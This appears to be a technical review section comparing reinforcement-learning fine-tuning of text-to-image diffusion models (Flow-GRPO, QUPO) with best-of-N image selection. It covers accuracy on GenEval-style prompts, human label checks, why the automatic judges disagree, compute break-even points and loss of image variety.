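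QUPO's main advantage is therefore that it improves single images without making the best of many worse. It did the same for BAGEL, a model that handles both language and images. With 64 images to choose from, BAGEL scored 0.717 untuned, 0.689 after standard training and 0.718 after QUPO. On GenEval, the benchmark used for training, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 0.88 with QUPO and 0.91 with Flow-GRPO at the same budget.

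### How many base images one tuned image is worth

A service usually has to choose between generating one image with a tuned model and several with the base model. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) defines the exchange rate as the number of base-model images needed to match one tuned-model image, and measures it for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and its public Flow-GRPO version. The reward came from GenEval's object detector rather than a model of human preference, so the results concern whether images are correct, not whether people like them.

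The 398 test prompts follow GenEval's wording but ask for new combinations or new objects. An image counted as correct only if it passed two automatic judges, an object detector and a vision-language model that answers questions about the prompt. The main picker was a different vision-language model, with 8 billion parameters, which answers a single yes-or-no question about whether the image shows what the prompt describes. A hypothetical perfect picker finds an image that both judges pass whenever one exists.

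| Image delivered | Correct according to both judges |
|---|---|
| One base image | 41.2% |
| Best of 16 base images, chosen by PickScore | 46.5% |
| Best of 16 base images, chosen by CLIP similarity | 47.2% |
| Best of 16 base images, chosen by the vision-language model | 58.8% |
| Best of 16 base images, perfect picker | 75.6% |
| One Flow-GRPO image | 68.0% |
| Best of 16 Flow-GRPO images, chosen by the vision-language model | 77.8% |

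A perfect picker needs 7.5 images from the base model to match one from the tuned model. None of the practical pickers matched it even with 32. Of the 34 points a perfect picker would gain by choosing from 16 images, PickScore captured only 5 and the vision-language model about half. A preference score seems to be a poor way to find images with the right number of objects.

Over-optimisation of the picker was slight. Across all prompts, accuracy with the vision-language model was still rising at N = 32. It declined only for new objects, falling 0.6 points after a peak at N = 20.

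The automatic judges gave different estimates of the gap, so people labelled the images in three separate checks. The table gives the share of prompts for which the chosen base image was correct, minus the share for one Flow-GRPO image, in percentage points. Of the 398 prompts, 79 specify the relative position of objects, such as a laptop to the left of a pizza.

| Who picks | Base images | All prompts | No position | Position |
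|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter picker, first check | 16 | −5.5 | +2.2 | −36.7 |
| 8-billion-parameter picker, second check | 16 | −6.5 | +1.6 | −39.2 |
| 38-billion-parameter picker | 16 | −2.3 | +5.6 | −34.2 |
| Perfect picker | 8 | −9.3 | +0.3 | −48.1 |
| Perfect picker | 32 | −4.8 | +4.1 | −40.5 |
| A person | 8 | 0.0 | +10.0 | −40.5 |

The perfect picker chooses by the automatic judges' standards, so a person can do better with the same eight images. For prompts that don't specify a position, people found a correct image among three from the base model about as often as a single image from the tuned model was correct. The last row may favour the base model somewhat, because the same person saw all the base images for a prompt consecutively.

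The tuned model was far ahead on prompts about positions, whoever picked the images. A person found a correct picture among eight base-model images for 52% of these prompts, while a single image from the tuned model was correct for 92%. The base model usually draws the wrong layout, so its eight images often include no correct one to pick.

An experiment on 33 prompts with large gains suggests that training matters most in the early sampling steps. When the tuned model ran the first 8 of 40 steps and the base model ran the rest, 89% of the gain remained. Only 30% remained when the base model went first. RefMix starts with the base model to preserve variety, so it could lose much of the gain on prompts about layout.

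Generating many more images with the base model narrowed the gap but did not close it. With up to 128 images per model, Flow-GRPO solved 20 prompts that the base model did not, and the base model solved 3 that Flow-GRPO did not. With 1,024 images, the base model solved 10 of those 20. Eight of the remaining ten prompts combined a position with unusual colours.

The tuned model did worse than best-of-16 on one type of prompt, which gave numbers for two kinds of object, such as three books and four bottles. People judged the best-of-16 image correct for 37% of these prompts and the tuned model's single image correct for 18%. This may be because Flow-GRPO's training prompts only specified the number of one kind of object.

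The automatic judges gave similar results for FLUX.1-dev, with an exchange rate of 6.4. For text rendering, the text reader used as the reward also works well for choosing the best image. When it was used this way, it took 5.6 base images to match one image from a Flow-GRPO model trained on text.

Wang and Ying's reversal did not appear in this study. When both models drew the same number of images and a perfect picker chose the best one, Flow-GRPO's lead fell from 27 points with one image to 12 with 32. On the 156 hardest prompts, it still led by 14 points with 128 images. The prompts probably explain much of the difference between the studies, though the scoring methods also differ. Bhatnagar's prompts keep to the templates that Flow-GRPO trained on, while GenEval2 includes prompts with up to ten elements. A reversal when many images are drawn is therefore a risk on prompts much harder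 than those in training, but it is not a general result.

### Why the judges disagreed

On the images from the first human check, best-of-16 scored 5.5 points lower than a single image from the tuned model when people judged them. It scored 10.8 points lower with the detector judge and 0.5 points higher with the vision-language judge.

The detector judge passed 90% of the tuned model's correct images but only 79% of the correct best-of-16 images. Most of the difference came from prompts with colours. For those, the judge uses the same colour classifier as the reward that Flow-GRPO trained on, so the tuned model has learned to draw colours that this classifier recognises. This explains only part of the difference, because some of it remained with another colour classifier.

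The vision-language judge accepted 95% of the correct images from both models, but it also accepted 35% of the incorrect best-of-16 images and 19% of the incorrect tuned images. A similar model had chosen each best-of-16 image over 15 others, so the remaining errors were of kinds that such models tend to miss.

These error rates reproduce the judge's result. People found best-of-16 correct for 70.4% of prompts and the tuned model correct for 75.9%. Applying the error rates to these figures gives judge totals of 0.95 × 70.4 + 0.347 × 29.6 = 77.1% for best-of-16 and 0.95 × 75.9 + 0.188 × 24.1 = 76.6% for the tuned model. Wrongly accepted images add 10.3 points to the first total and 4.5 to the second, which is enough to hide the tuned model's 5.5-point lead in the human ratings.

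Using one vision-language model to pick images and a different one to judge them is therefore a weak safeguard, and this limitation applies to Wang and Ying's check with separate models. Human labels on the selected images are stronger evidence than labels from either kind of automatic judge. Two researchers provided nearly all of Bhatnagar's labels in these checks, but in each check they agreed on at least 97% of the images they both judged.

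### When training pays for itself

On an A100, one 512 × 512 image takes 1.75 seconds with either model, because the LoRA weights can be merged into the base model. The picker adds only 0.04 seconds per image. Best-of-16 therefore takes 28.7 seconds per prompt, about 27 seconds more than one tuned image. If training takes H GPU-hours, it pays for itself after

3,600 H / 27 prompts.

A training run of 1,000 GPU-hours would save as much compute as it used after about 134,000 prompts. The owner of the Flow-GRPO code puts the GenEval run at about 2,000 GPU-hours, which doubles the number of prompts needed. Later runs used much less compute. He and colleagues' Flow-GRPO run, estimated earlier at 220 GPU-hours, would need about 29,000 prompts.

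The calculation compares only computation, but the two options also differ in quality. If the prompts include many positions, the tuned model is also more accurate. If they include none and users are happy to look at three images themselves, sampling takes only 3.5 seconds more than generating one tuned image, so training for 1,000 GPU-hours saves computation only after about a million prompts.

Stopping unpromising images early could reduce the compute needed for best-of-16. Bhatnagar tried ranking rough previews after 8 of the 40 steps and finishing only the best one. Accuracy fell by 1.2 points on the prompts used to choose this setting, but by 7.2 points on the test prompts.

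### ImageReward as the picker

Two other studies from 2026 used ImageReward to choose among images from older models. *Training-Free Adaptation of Diffusion Models via Doob's h-Transform* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared best-of-K on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with methods that intervene during sampling. FK-Steering, DAS and BFS use the reward to decide which partly denoised images get more computation. DOIT, the paper's own method, tries several random next latents at each step, scores a quick estimate of the finished image from each, and shifts the step towards the latents that score higher.

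| Method | ImageReward, K = 4 | ImageReward, K = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-K | 0.702 | 0.896 |
| FK-Steering | 0.743 | 0.926 |
| DAS | 0.878 | 1.052 |
| BFS | 0.882 | 1.087 |
| Best-of-K with DOIT | 0.875 | 1.001 |
| BFS with DOIT | 0.950 | 1.115 |

DOIT with four images nearly matched plain selection from eight. It makes no extra calls to the denoiser, and in a test with a different reward it increased generation time from 1.26 to 1.71 seconds per image, excluding scoring. But ImageReward both steered the images and measured the result, so part of every gain in the table may come from ImageReward's errors.

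Gourabathina, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling*, avoided that problem by using ImageReward to select images and GenEval to score them. Their method, TrailMix, generates four images in parallel, makes a short preview of each result, and replaces weak candidates with copies of strong ones. The last column shows the number of denoiser calls per prompt.

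| Model and method | GenEval, overall | Counting | Position | Denoiser calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stable Diffusion 1.4** | | | | |
| One image | 45.3 | 35.0 | 5.0 | 200 |
| Best of 4 | 53.9 | 52.5 | 6.0 | 800 |
| Best of 8 | 56.3 | 57.5 | 7.0 | 1,600 |
| TrailMix | 56.3 | 61.3 | 8.0 | 928 |
| **Stable Diffusion XL** | | | | |
| One image | 54.0 | 40.0 | 6.0 | 200 |
| Best of 4 | 63.0 | 53.7 | 9.0 | 800 |
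| Best of 8 | 69.2 | 73.8 | 14.0 | 1,600 |
| TrailMix | 69.4 | 71.3 | 17.0 | 928 |

Selection improved counting far more than position, which is consistent with the human checks on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. TrailMix matched best-of-8 overall with 42% fewer denoiser calls, though it used 12 calls to ImageReward instead of 8.

### Selecting from a model that is already tuned

Training and selection can work together. In Bhatnagar's test, choosing the best of 16 images with the vision-language picker raised Flow-GRPO's accuracy by 9.8 points, compared with 17.5 points for the base model. The tuned model gained less partly because it started higher. With a perfect picker, the base model needed 15.6 images to match the better of two tuned images, and 32 were not enough to match the best of four.

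For preference rewards, Wang and Ying's results suggest tuning first and then selecting, since the tuned models kept their lead at every N. For difficult compositions, a developer who has the compute to generate dozens of images per prompt may do better with the base model or with QUPO.

### Variety across repeated requests

A user who sends the same prompt again gets the best of N new images, so the variety across requests is the variety of p_N, the distribution of those best images. Choosing the best of N can make an image at most N times as likely as it was under the base model. But at N = 16, about 81% of delivered images come from the top-scoring tenth of the base model's output, and only one in 65,536 comes from the lower-scoring half.

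How much variety this removes depends on which differences between images affect the score. Suppose the base model draws two kinds of picture equally often, and scores within each kind vary normally with the same standard deviation. If one kind scores half a standard deviation higher on average, picking the best of 16 images returns that kind 71% of the time. If every picture of one kind outscores every picture of the other, even by a trivial amount, the lower-scoring kind appears on average once in 65,536 requests.

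The second case shows a drawback of best-of-N compared with exact tilting. It uses only the order of the scores, so a difference of 0.001 counts as much as a difference of 1. The tilted distribution uses the size of the difference, and with a moderate β it would leave two kinds of image with nearly equal scores about equally common. Best-of-N would do the same if it chose at random among candidates whose scores are practically tied.

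Fine-tuning reduces the range of images a model produces, and selecting among its outputs narrows that range further. On GenEval2 prompts, the average LPIPS distance between unselected images was 0.698 for the base model, 0.576 for Flow-GRPO and 0.645 for QUPO. By Bhatnagar's measure, 32 images for one prompt were equivalent to 4.3 clearly different images for the base model and 3.1 for Flow-GRPO. Generating more candidates doesn't bring back kinds of images that the tuned model no longer produces. With the base model, a service can show several of the N candidates instead of only the selected one, without extra sampling.
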